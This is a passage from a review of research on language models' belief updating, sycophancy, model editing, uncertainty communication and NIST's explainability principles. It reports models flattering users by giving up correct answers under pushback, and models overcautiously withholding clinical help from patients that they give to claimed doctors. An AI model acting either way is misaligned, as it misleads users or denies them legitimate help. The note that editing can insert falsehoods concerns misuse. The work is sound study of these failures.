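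The models in this experiment also received no new evidence while they reasoned. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o passages along with questions and asked how confident they were. Supporting passages raised confidence, as they should. On science questions, GPT-4o's confidence rose from 92.5% to 98.6%. Irrelevant passages, such as one about a flat tyre given with a question about how animal cells get energy, should change nothing, but they lowered GPT-3.5's confidence from 85% to 71% and its accuracy from 67% to 53%.

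Imran and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2025 using base models, which have had no conversational training. In a typical test, they gave a model a remark about literature, added evidence such as "I prefer reading social observers", and measured how the probabilities it assigned to "My favourite author is Jane Austen" and "My favourite author is William Shakespeare" changed. Across 6,460 such comparisons per model, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with nearly 15 billion parameters. The coefficient had a strong positive correlation with model size.

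However, every model Imran and colleagues tested updated too little. In the ten for which they list figures, the slope was between 0.30 and 0.48, so the typical change was less than half of what it should have been. They are unsure why, but suspect that the evidence phrases were much less likely as text than the names they supported. Their figures are token probabilities, so they may be a poor guide to what a chatbot would state when asked.

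Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, applied the same coefficient to longer interactions. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played games against opponents whose type, cards or identity they had to infer. The researchers asked the models for their beliefs and also used probes to estimate those beliefs from the models' internal activity. The probes' estimates began closer to Bayesian updating than the models' statements, but their coefficient fell below half its initial value by round 10 in simple repeated games and by turn 3 in more complex ones. For Llama in the repeated games, the slope started near 1 and then fell, meaning the model reacted less and less to new evidence.

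Every prompt contained the full history of the game, so forgetting does not explain this. The networks may have tracked an opponent's average behaviour instead of the accumulated weight of evidence. A new move changes an average of ten moves much less than an average of two, although it is equally good evidence in both cases. The models also had to reply with only their move, without written reasoning, the condition in which Filbry and colleagues found large errors too.

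Other recent work finds departures from Bayes' theorem in different settings:

- Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared models' conclusions about four fixed hypotheses with what followed from the models' own starting probabilities and their own estimates of the evidence. Their title states the verdict.
- *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that a model estimating an unknown function from the same data points could reach different conclusions depending on the order in which it received them.
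- Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Its own earlier answers are not evidence about the world, yet its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling down.

A model's stated probabilities may be incoherent and still be a reliable guide to how it will act. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats whether stated probabilities are coherent and whether an agent acts on them as separate questions, since someone can consistently act on credences that break the laws of probability. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent will act on its stated confidence has to test that directly.

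### Why the verdicts differ

Conditionalisation specifies how to use a likelihood ratio, such as the "four times likelier" in the first example, but not how to obtain one. In ProteinWorld, the prompt supplied everything needed to work out the ratio, and the rest was calculation, which written reasoning and code handle well. When a lawyer mentions a new witness, the tool has to estimate for itself how probable it is that such a witness would come forward if the client were in the right, and how probable if not. A model that leans towards one side can skew both estimates in that side's favour and still apply Bayes' theorem correctly.

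Filbry and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B was almost exact on simple ProteinWorld problems throughout. In Twenty Questions, however, it had to judge for itself how well each animal fitted the answers, and it stayed mostly consistent for only about ten questions. Even there, the researchers took its judgements about animals as given, so wrongly believing that otters avoid water would not have lowered its score.

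An example from Kim, Kim and Thorne shows how much depends on those judgements. They gave GPT-3.5 school mathematics problems along with worked solutions whose steps they had falsified. Its confidence rose from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. If the model took the solutions to be reliable, it was right to become more confident in the answers they supported. Its mistake was to trust the solutions, and coherence alone does not rule that out.

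In a calculation, a model can also check whether each step follows, as Gemma did for thousands of unnecessary tokens after it had the right answer. On a contested question, its reasoning consists of arguments, and it can keep producing them for the view it began with. Most of the models tested on open questions were also older and had little or no special training in reasoning. DeepSeek R1's better results suggest that such training might reduce entrenchment, but He and colleagues did not study this systematically.

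Success on exercises with exact answers therefore doesn't prove to an auditor that a system will weigh real evidence well. It is still useful evidence about products that resemble the exercises, such as a tool that combines the results of medical tests with known error rates. For open questions, the Martingale Score is the most practical of the three measures because it requires only a first and a final estimate. Because the score is ambiguous, an auditor should use questions whose answers will become known, to check the calibration of the first estimates as well.

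### Training on an ideal Bayesian's answers

Developers can also train models to update better. In a 2026 study in *Nature Communications*, Linlu Qiu and colleagues examined how language models infer a user's preferences from a series of choices, for example between flights. The models did not update as Bayes' theorem prescribes. The researchers then trained them to imitate the answers of a program that did, including its wrong guesses in the early rounds, when it had seen few choices. Such guesses can teach a model how much it can reasonably conclude from limited evidence, which correct answers cannot. The models improved at this task and at others they had not been trained on.

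Kim, Lee and colleagues used a different kind of training, which penalised a model when its probabilities drifted as it repeated its answers. This substantially reduced the drift without making the answers less accurate.

Qiu and colleagues' method trains a model to imitate an ideal program, which can be written only for tasks with known probabilities. It is still unclear how far the habit carries over to judging a contested political claim or a new witness. Even a model that had fully acquired the habit would depend on its starting credences and its sense of what counts as evidence, and this training does not by itself correct either.

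## Changing its mind under pressure and as the world changes

A legal research tool correctly tells a lawyer that the time limit for a claim is two years. The lawyer replies "I think it's three", and the tool agrees. This is sycophancy, which means choosing or changing an answer to agree with the user rather than to follow the evidence. The opposite failure is keeping a first answer despite conclusive evidence against it. This would have happened if the lawyer had pasted in a new statute extending the limit to three years and the tool had still answered "two".

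A rule against one of these failures can encourage the other, since a tool can avoid caving in by ignoring every objection, and can meet a demand for openness by accepting every one. To meet both demands, it has to recognise which replies are evidence, so a requirement has to specify what counts as evidence. Plain disagreement is hard to classify because it is usually weak evidence rather than none.

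### How much a disagreement is worth

Suppose a system is 80% sure of each of its answers, and 80% of them are right. Users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, they object to 24 of the 80 right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Of the 36 answers that draw an objection, 24 are right, so the system's confidence after an objection should fall from 80% to 67%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result, since an objection halves the odds that an answer is right from 4:1 to 2:1.

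The system should therefore keep its answer but express less certainty. If the use requires at least 75% confidence, the system should now hand the question to a person. When an answer draws no objection, the system's confidence should rise to 87.5%, because 56 of the 64 such answers are right.

If the same user repeats the objection, the system's confidence should hardly change, because someone who objected once would probably do so again whether or not the answer was right. An objection from a second user who judged independently, with the same error rates, would lower confidence to 50%. An objection from a specialist who disputes 90% of wrong answers and only 5% of right ones would lower it from 80% to 18%, and the system should change its answer.

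The right response to "that's wrong" therefore depends on who is objecting, which a chatbot often can't verify, since anyone can claim to be a pharmacist. But a supplier could estimate how often its users object to correct answers and how often they object to incorrect ones by checking a sample of disputed and undisputed answers.

### Too stubborn and too easily moved

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compares models' reactions to advice with what Bayes' theorem prescribes. Most of its results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google.

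1. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers calculated its confidence from its token probabilities, after correcting them with temperature scaling.
2. They told the model that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, agreed or disagreed with it, or they withheld the other model's answer. This adviser did not exist.
3. They showed the model its own first answer or replaced it with "xx".
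4. The model gave a final answer, and they calculated its confidence again.

The model changed its mind in 13% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 33% when it could not. When the adviser disagreed, these rates rose to 39% and 85%, respectively. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer gave it no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model, so the model was not just deferring to any answer it was shown.

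The model also gave opposing advice too much weight. When its first answer was hidden, its confidence changed 2.58 times as much as it should have after disagreement, but only 1.1 times as much after agreement. For example, if a model is 80% sure and an adviser that is right 60% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall by about 7 points. A fall 2.58 times as large would be about 19 points.

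The clearest error involved an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss on a question with two options. Its advice should change nothing, yet the model usually switched answers if its initial confidence was below 77%. When the adviser was 60% accurate, the model usually switched if its confidence was below 92%, although the correct threshold is 60%.

In an ordinary chat, where the first answer stays visible, the two errors partly cancelled. After opposing advice, the model was on average about 9 points too confident in its first answer. A test that measured only this average would not show how large each error was.

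Kumaran and colleagues doubt that sycophancy explains the whole pattern, because a sycophantic model would overweight agreement too. Their experiment is an imperfect model of a conversation, since real users don't come with a stated accuracy. GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024, were also more likely to keep an answer they could see. In the journal version, Kumaran and colleagues report that both tendencies carry over from factual questions to reasoning tasks. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) extends the concern to the confidence that models state in words.

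### What a flip rate hides

Researchers usually measure sycophancy with a flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after a user objects. This rate counts fixing a wrong answer the same as abandoning a right one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports the two separately. Under pushback, the two models switched from right answers to wrong ones about 42% and 43% of the time, and from wrong answers to right ones 12.5% and 14% of the time. If the first model began with 80 right answers out of 100 and a user objected to all of them, it would lose about 33 right answers and gain two or three.

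Leading models also differ widely in how often they change their answers when challenged. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented seven of them with arguments against their answers and found flip rates from 17.5% to 97.3%, depending on the model and the subject. A model's accuracy did not predict whether it would keep its answers. Models were more likely to flip when told that the opposing argument was their own.

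A single flip rate is a poor basis for ranking models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether the actions in 240 short stories were morally wrong. The user then either stated the opposite view or challenged the answer without stating a view. Because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure, the researchers also ran a control condition in which they deleted the user's remark and asked again.

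GPT-5-mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite view, but only 5 points more often when the user just challenged its answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. Across the ten models compared, a model's rank under one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to its rank under the other. Pressure had a much larger effect on stories where a model's own repeated answers were nearly evenly split.

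Changing one's mind about a moral question is not necessarily an error, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. Under pressure, one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. An auditor can learn more from that difference than from how often each model changed its answer.

Flip rates also miss cases where a model partly gives in. A worthless objection can lower a model's confidence from 80% to 55% without changing its answer. *BASIL* (2025) can detect this because it compares the probability a model gives after new information with the one Bayes' theorem implies, given the model's starting probability.

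### Less sycophantic or just less responsive

Training a model to resist pressure may also make it ignore evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how four small open models responded to pressure and to evidence. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?". When the first answer was wrong, the researchers gave the model a note containing relevant evidence, presented either as a reference or as the user's opinion. The table shows averages over four sets of questions.

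| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer, given a reference note | Corrected it when the note was the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Some of the changes in the first column may have been reasonable, since a model with little confidence in its answer can have reason to change it after even an unsupported suggestion. But that is unlikely to justify rates of 70%. Qwen's results suggest that a model can resist pressure without losing most of its ability to learn from evidence.

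Ma and colleagues then trained each model to keep its right answers under pressure. This reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set, but in nine of those 12 it also made the model worse at using at least one form of the evidence. Some of these losses were small. The worst was for Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking task, where yielding fell by 33 percentage points but correction from reference notes fell by 54. Training models both to resist pressure and to use evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it.

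Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar pattern in current models. They added a claim to exam questions and varied who made it. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 98% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also hardly distinguished between a user's suggestion and a credible source's. Huang and Zhang likewise found that Opus 5 didn't change its position on their moral questions.

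Ignoring a textbook can be reasonable if a model can work out the answer itself. But in half of these cases, Opus 5's own answer was wrong and the suggested one was right, so it often kept its answer when it should have changed it. Instructions warning models about users' mistakes also made the models less responsive to reliable sources.

Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy is mostly a mistake in weighing information, and less an attempt to please than people assume. In one test, they told a model that only an independent grader would see its answer. The model still followed the user's false claim about as often as when the user would read it. This is good evidence about factual questions, but excessive praise for a user's work may have different causes. The researchers did not find consistent evidence that the two share a mechanism.

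A requirement should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer was right, because a reliable textbook is occasionally wrong and a baseless guess is occasionally right. For instance, it could treat a passage from an official source as a reason to change an answer, a user's calculation as a reason to recheck it, and a bare objection as a reason to lower confidence slightly. An auditor would then report how often the system changed its answers in each case, since any one of these rates is easy to improve at the expense of the others.

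### Three places where an answer can change

A user's objection affects a deployed system's answers in one conversation. Its answers can also change because it retrieves different documents or because its weights, the numbers in its network learned during training, have changed. Each kind of change leaves different evidence.

| Where | Who causes the change | Whom it affects | What an auditor can check |
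|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The user, and the supplier through its standing instructions | Usually one user, until the conversation ends | Replies to scripted objections, with and without evidence |
| Retrieved documents | The supplier that chooses the sources, and anyone who writes or alters them | Everyone whose question brings up the document | Logs of what the system retrieved, and tests with outdated, altered or missing documents |
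| The weights | The developer, by training or editing the model | Everyone who uses that version | Version records, and the same questions before and after the change |

Without logs and version records, an auditor who sees a different answer this month can't tell whether the law changed, someone altered a document, or the developer released a new model. Only the supplier can keep all of these records, so it should be required to.

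### Old memory and new documents

A model's weights reflect its training text, which ends at the knowledge cut-off date. After that date, some of what the model learned becomes false, even if no user disputes it. For example, a court decision that was good law at the cut-off may since have lost its authority. A test that checked only whether cited cases exist would not catch a model citing that decision as current law, because the case is real.

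A model's confidence in facts that can change, such as who holds a particular office, should fall over time. If its confidence was 100% in January, and 2% of such officeholders leave each month, its confidence should be about 83% in October (0.98 multiplied by itself nine times). To adjust, the model needs its training cut-off and today's date, which the supplier can include in its instructions. An auditor can test this with questions whose answers changed after the cut-off.

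The usual remedy is to retrieve current documents, but these may conflict with the model's memory. Neither source should always take priority, because the document may be newer than the model's training text or it may be wrong. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues tried to make models rely more on documents by replacing names of people, places and organisations in the training text with placeholders such as "PERSON184". The models learned how language works but few facts about particular people or places.

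With retrieved Wikipedia passages, one of these models scored 44.9% on a set of general questions, compared with 35.7% for an ordinary model trained on the same text with the names left in. It also declined to answer more often (19% of the time, compared with 11%). Without documents, these models answered factual questions barely better than chance. The largest had about 3 billion parameters and little training by commercial standards, so the results do not show that a leading model would benefit. A model that knows few facts would also have little to check a false document against.

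Models can also treat a user's claim about a source as if it were the source itself. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, the result of a lookup tool was among the most persuasive sources, but most models were moved nearly as much when a user only said that the tool had returned that result. A lawyer could mislead a research tool this way by misremembering a quotation. The supplier's software can identify which text the lookup tool returned, so an auditor could reasonably expect the system to treat that text differently from a user's report of it.

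### Editing one fact

Retrieval leaves the old fact in the weights. To replace it, a developer can train the model further or use model editing, which adjusts the weights until the model gives a new answer to a particular prompt. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, treat model editing as belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should fit new information into its existing beliefs. It is difficult to decide which connected facts should change too.

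Some consequences of changing a model's belief are certain. If a developer changes its belief about a person's birthplace from Paris to Rome, its belief about the country of birth must change from France to Italy. Other consequences are only probable. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the model's estimate of the probability that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. In some cases there is no clear answer. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Under a traditional theory of belief revision, the model should give up the beliefs that explain least, but philosophers have no agreed way to identify them.

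Hase and colleagues therefore built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer. They used names and facts from the Wikidata database but chose which facts depended on which. A person's education, for example, affected their probable occupation. They trained a small language model on sentences about this world and used a Bayesian program to calculate how each edit should affect connected facts.

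Across 5,000 edits, the model always learned the new fact itself. But where an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a connected question, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. In one example, an edit changed the university a woman had attended, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make this inference. It also did not affirm that the sentence it had just learned "is true".

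The 1% figure is not an estimate for commercial products. The model had only 83 million parameters and had not properly learned what words such as "not" mean, and the researchers tried just one editing method. They acknowledge that a larger model might do better. Still, the experiment shows that a successful edit to one sentence is poor evidence that the model has absorbed the fact.

Later work has found other side effects, including the underconfidence that Hasegawa and colleagues reported. A change meant to fix one behaviour can also affect others. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights chosen only because they contributed to sycophancy. The models yielded less to users and kept most of their other abilities, but also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

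Editing confidence is harder still, because a model can express it through token probabilities or in words. Hase and colleagues describe a developer who wants to raise a model's confidence in an answer from 80% to 95%. The developer could raise the answer's token probability to 0.95, but the model might still write "I am 80% sure" after it. The edit would pass a test of token probabilities, but users would see no improvement.

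An auditor can test an edit to a model most reliably by checking the consequences that must follow from it and the unrelated facts that should stay the same. Probable consequences are worth testing only where there is an agreed figure for how much they should change. The auditor should also ask for the source of the new fact, since the same methods can insert falsehoods, and most of the model-editing tests that Hase and colleagues reviewed inserted them.

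## Whether stated uncertainty helps the person who relies on it

People who rely on an AI system usually see only its words, so even well-calibrated confidence helps them only if they can tell from those words which answers to doubt. Experiments suggest that readers are bad at this by default, and that stated uncertainty helps when it accompanies incorrect answers. If it is poorly placed, it can change how much people trust the system without improving their decisions.

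### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia, and calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities. They showed 122 people the questions with the models' answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

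For another 179 people, the researchers varied the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and whether the explanation was long, short or missing. Each table cell gives the calibration error, then the AUROC. The last column covers only cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence.

| Model | The model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
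|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10, 0.75 | 0.26, 0.59 | 0.15, 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15, 0.75 | 0.29, 0.60 | 0.23, 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14, 0.78 | 0.17, 0.59 | 0.11, 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' token probabilities distinguished them fairly well. Readers also thought the answers to the exam questions were more accurate than they were. The study may exaggerate this overconfidence, because the researchers chose questions to cover every level of model confidence, which made the models less accurate than usual. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the chosen trivia questions but 85% of a larger sample, so readers who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions does not explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

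Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them spot errors. Readers' average AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

Matching the wording to the model's confidence narrowed both gaps. But Steyvers and colleagues simulated the matching by discarding estimates where the wording did not fit the model's confidence, and they chose the cut-offs between the three wordings to give good results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's figures were 0.20 and 0.65, a smaller but still clear improvement.

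On the exam questions, participants also chose an answer themselves. Matched wording helped them judge the model's answers but did not make their own more accurate. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could often sense that an answer was doubtful, but did not know enough to replace it. Stated doubts are probably most useful to people who have some way to check the answer, such as a lawyer who can look up a case.

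### Doubt about right answers and wrong ones

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether an AI system's stated doubts lead people to reject its wrong actions while still accepting its right ones. In the study's puzzle, a person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and an AI system tries to pick it from 24 similar pieces. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges and asked what they would do next. Most of them could not see the board.

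With the system's original messages, participants accepted 78% of wrong moves and could not tell them from right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to each message, and an expression of doubt to the messages for about half of the wrong moves. Participants then accepted only 36% of wrong moves but still accepted 74% of right ones. Some of this improvement came from the descriptions, which let participants notice when the system had picked a different piece from the one requested.

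The researchers could place these doubts well only because they knew which moves were wrong. For another group, they placed the same doubts wherever the model's own stated probabilities were spread over many pieces. The system sounded about as unsure as before, but participants' decisions did not improve. This is unsurprising, since the model's stated probabilities had an AUROC of just 0.5 on the moves in this study, which is no better than chance. The result is strong evidence against displaying a signal this poor, but only weak evidence against displaying a good one. Participants also reported only what they would do, and they might act differently in a live task.

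*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 192 people without medical jobs answered eight hard medical questions with a model's help. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. Some saw a figure for the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, some a figure for each reasoning step, and some saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

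| Uncertainty display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% |

No display of uncertainty significantly improved accuracy or made people more selective about which answers they accepted. Highlighting individual words increased agreement overall, perhaps because the words without highlighting seemed reliable. Showing figures for each step reduced web searches from 34% of questions to 25%. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used ordinary methods of estimating uncertainty, which are often overconfident, so more accurate estimates might have worked better.

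Even a well-calibrated signal may flag many right answers. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), lowering a model's error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of its valid answers. If the system instead attached a warning to every answer it would have discarded, it would flag about 23 of the 25 wrong answers in every 100, and at least 38 of the 75 right ones. More than 60% of its warnings would be false alarms, and users might reasonably start to ignore them.

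People may be better at choosing which answers to rely on when they have evidence about the particular answer, such as a source or a visible inconsistency. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Visible inconsistencies in an explanation also made people less likely to accept a wrong answer.

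### Why a general disclaimer does not help

Many chatbots display a notice such as "AI can make mistakes" with every answer. The notice may inform someone who thought the system never made mistakes, but it doesn't help them decide which answers to check, because it appears with right and wrong answers alike.

When a model expresses doubt about only some of its answers, the doubt can help a reader judge which are wrong, though at present it often helps little. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models expressed doubt without being asked on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Answers with a doubt were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for answers without one. A reader who trusted every answer that came without a doubt would accept about three quarters of the wrong ones.

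A fuller warning can reduce trust without showing people when to rely on a system. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, ran an experiment on health information with 500 people. One group saw only a standard disclaimer, and the others first read cards describing particular risks. The cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and cards about health reduced it further. But the cards increased people's confidence in deciding when to rely on a model only among those who already knew more about AI.

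Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, so the experiment does not show whether anyone accepted fewer wrong answers. Every group got a disclaimer, so it also cannot show what the standard notice achieves by itself. Lower trust could be harmful if it made people ignore good medical information.

### Trustworthiness as a relation

Karnatak and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a relation between a particular user and a particular output. On their account, a system is trustworthy when the user has adequate grounds to rely on the output, check it, challenge it or set it aside. An answer that a pharmacist can safely use might therefore be untrustworthy for a patient who has no way to evaluate it. They propose three conditions:

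- **Humility** means that the system communicates the limits of its competence.
- **Access** means that the user can inspect the evidence for an output, see why the system selected it, and challenge the result.
- **Resistance to epistemic injustice** means that the system does not discount what people know, or their need for guidance, because of who they are.

The first part of humility is telling the user what to do about a limitation. For example, "I could not find this case in a legal database, so look it up before citing it" does this, while "This may be inaccurate" does not. Steyvers and colleagues' results support this part, since their participants recognised doubtful answers but could not improve on them. Research on health warnings also supports it. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they also told people how to respond.

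The second part is keeping the warning across turns. If the lawyer asks "Are you sure it's real?", the tool should repeat that it could not find the case. It should drop the warning only if new evidence justifies it, such as a copy of the decision from the court's website.

### When caution withholds help

A response can sound humble and still fail the user. IatroBench, a 2026 benchmark of 60 clinical scenarios, measures harm from withholding necessary help as well as harm from dangerous advice. It presents 22 of the scenarios twice with the same facts, once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's consultation. Across the five models compared, the doctor's version received more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed instructions for safely reducing the dose of a drug, while a patient with the same problem was told to see a professional.

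That advice would be sensible for most patients, but the scenarios describe people who cannot get ordinary care or for whom it has already failed. An automated judge found no harm from omission in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated harmful, so a test using this judge would have counted many of these refusals as safe.

Karnatak and colleagues connect the case to all three conditions. It most clearly fails the third, because the amount of help depends on the user's claimed profession. The refusal may also fail on access, since it does not show what the model withheld or how to challenge the decision. It may fail on humility because the patient cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Karnatak and colleagues acknowledge that confirming the last two failures would require evidence about how real users understand such refusals.

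Treating doctors differently gives people a reason to lie and leaves honest patients with less help, because a chatbot usually cannot verify that someone is a doctor. One possible defence is that a doctor can monitor a patient for withdrawal symptoms, and Karnatak and colleagues allow differences that are explicit and justified.

They also describe how users interpreted refusals by AVA-AI, a research assistant used by more than 2,200 professionals. When it had about 50 reports, it declined 40% to 70% of questions, and users took this as a sign that it was not very capable. After its collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users could see a refusal as a judgement that the evidence was insufficient. This is weak evidence about how to word a refusal, because the system itself had improved, and users had been right that the earlier version was limited.

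### Whether all three conditions are necessary

Karnatak and colleagues claim that each condition is necessary for trustworthiness. Suppose a hospital's drug tool correctly warns a doctor about a dangerous combination, states which parts of the warning are uncertain, links to the relevant guidance and lets her dispute the result. But it gives worse answers to patients who write in a regional dialect, so it fails the third condition. The doctor still has good grounds to rely on the warning. If trustworthiness is a relation between one user and one output, it is hard to see how the tool's treatment of other users removes those grounds.

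One reply is that injustice often distorts the output itself. In another of their cases, models that matched résumés to jobs favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of racial comparisons between otherwise identical résumés. A recruiter who relied on such a ranking would be misled about the candidates' qualifications. But this reply doesn't apply to the doctor, whose warning is accurate and well supported. The third condition therefore seems necessary for offering a system to everyone it affects, but not always for one person to be justified in relying on it.

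Access raises a similar problem. If outside auditors had found that warnings of this kind were right 99.9% of the time, the doctor could reasonably rely on one without seeing its sources, as she relies on a blood test. Karnatak and colleagues allow for audits when a supplier cannot disclose its sources, and they let the required level of each condition vary with the context. Varying the level makes their claim easier to defend but harder to test, because they could answer almost any counterexample by lowering it.

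Their advice to assess the conditions separately is sound even if the conditions are not all necessary. A tool that scored 95, 95 and 20 out of 100 would average 70, which would hide a serious failure. They acknowledge that the framework does not yet provide a way to calculate such scores. For humility, an auditor could start from the reliance experiments by giving users the same answers with and without the system's warnings and measuring how many right and wrong answers they accept in each case.

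## What laws, standards and developers' specifications now ask for

Official texts name many of the properties researchers have measured but rarely specify how much of each is enough. The US standards institute NIST asks for "sufficient" confidence, and the EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The company that builds the system largely decides what these words mean.

### From "or" to "and" in NIST's principle

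In August 2020 NIST invited comments on *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)*, by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020). The fourth principle, "Knowledge Limits", covers when a system should answer. Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* (2020) quotes the draft wording, which says a system operates only under the conditions it was designed for "or" when it is sufficiently confident in its output. The final version, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), replaces "or" with "and".

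Phillips and colleagues illustrate two ways a system can exceed its limits with the example of a program that identifies birds from photographs. A user might submit a picture of something other than a bird, such as an apple. Or the picture might show a bird but be so blurry that the program's confidence in its best answer falls below an internal threshold. In both cases the program should decline to answer and give the reason, for example that it found a bird but the image quality is too low to identify it.

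The table applies the two wordings literally to four photographs.

| Photograph | Designed for it? | Confident? | "Or" (2020) | "And" (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sharp picture of a cardinal | Yes | Yes | May answer | May answer |
| A blurry picture of a bird | Yes | No | May answer | Must decline |
| An apple that the program takes for a cardinal | No | Yes | May answer | Must decline |
| An apple that resembles no bird it knows | No | No | Must decline | Must decline |

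The third case is realistic because a simple classifier divides all of its confidence among the species it was trained on, with no option for "not a bird". If it has only three species and a red apple gets scores of 6, 2 and 1, the softmax gives about 98% confidence that the apple is a cardinal. Under the draft wording, that confidence would have been enough to permit the answer.

NIST may have meant "and" all along, but an auditor would have had to work with the published word. Stephanie Tsuei, a graduate student who also worked on testing autonomous systems at the aerospace company Northrop Grumman, had asked for the change to "and" in a comment. Tsuei (2020) argues that machine learning assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data. A system may do well on other cases, but she thinks it should need extra testing before it is used on them, just as an aircraft needs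 extra testing if its builder uses an off-the-shelf part in a way it was not designed for. Another commenter, Hyatt (2020), proposed a longer rewrite that would also have made the designed conditions compulsory. The comments don't show that either writer caused the change.

### What the final wording leaves open

The "and" makes the principle stricter, but both conditions are hard to check. Phillips and colleagues do not set a confidence threshold or require the confidence to be calibrated. Tsuei cites the 2017 study by Guo and colleagues, in which only about 60% of the answers that one network gave at 90% confidence were right. If a supplier set the threshold at 90%, those answers would meet the condition even though about four in ten were wrong.

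The condition about design suits a program with a narrow job, but it does little to restrict a chatbot designed to answer almost anything. Steven Schwartz's question about bankruptcy and time limits was well within the range of questions people ask ChatGPT. The principle is also older than ChatGPT. In September 2021, Phillips and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no system could yet discuss its explanations with a user.

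Two of the public comments seem to disagree about whether a system may give a probability instead of declining to answer. Hyatt wanted NIST to let a system answer despite low confidence if it gave a well-calibrated estimate of its uncertainty. For example, the system might give one possibility 50%, another 25%, and five others 5% each. A doctor who learns that a serious illness has a 25% probability can order a test for it, but she has nothing to act on if the system declines to answer. NIST's final principle doesn't include this option.

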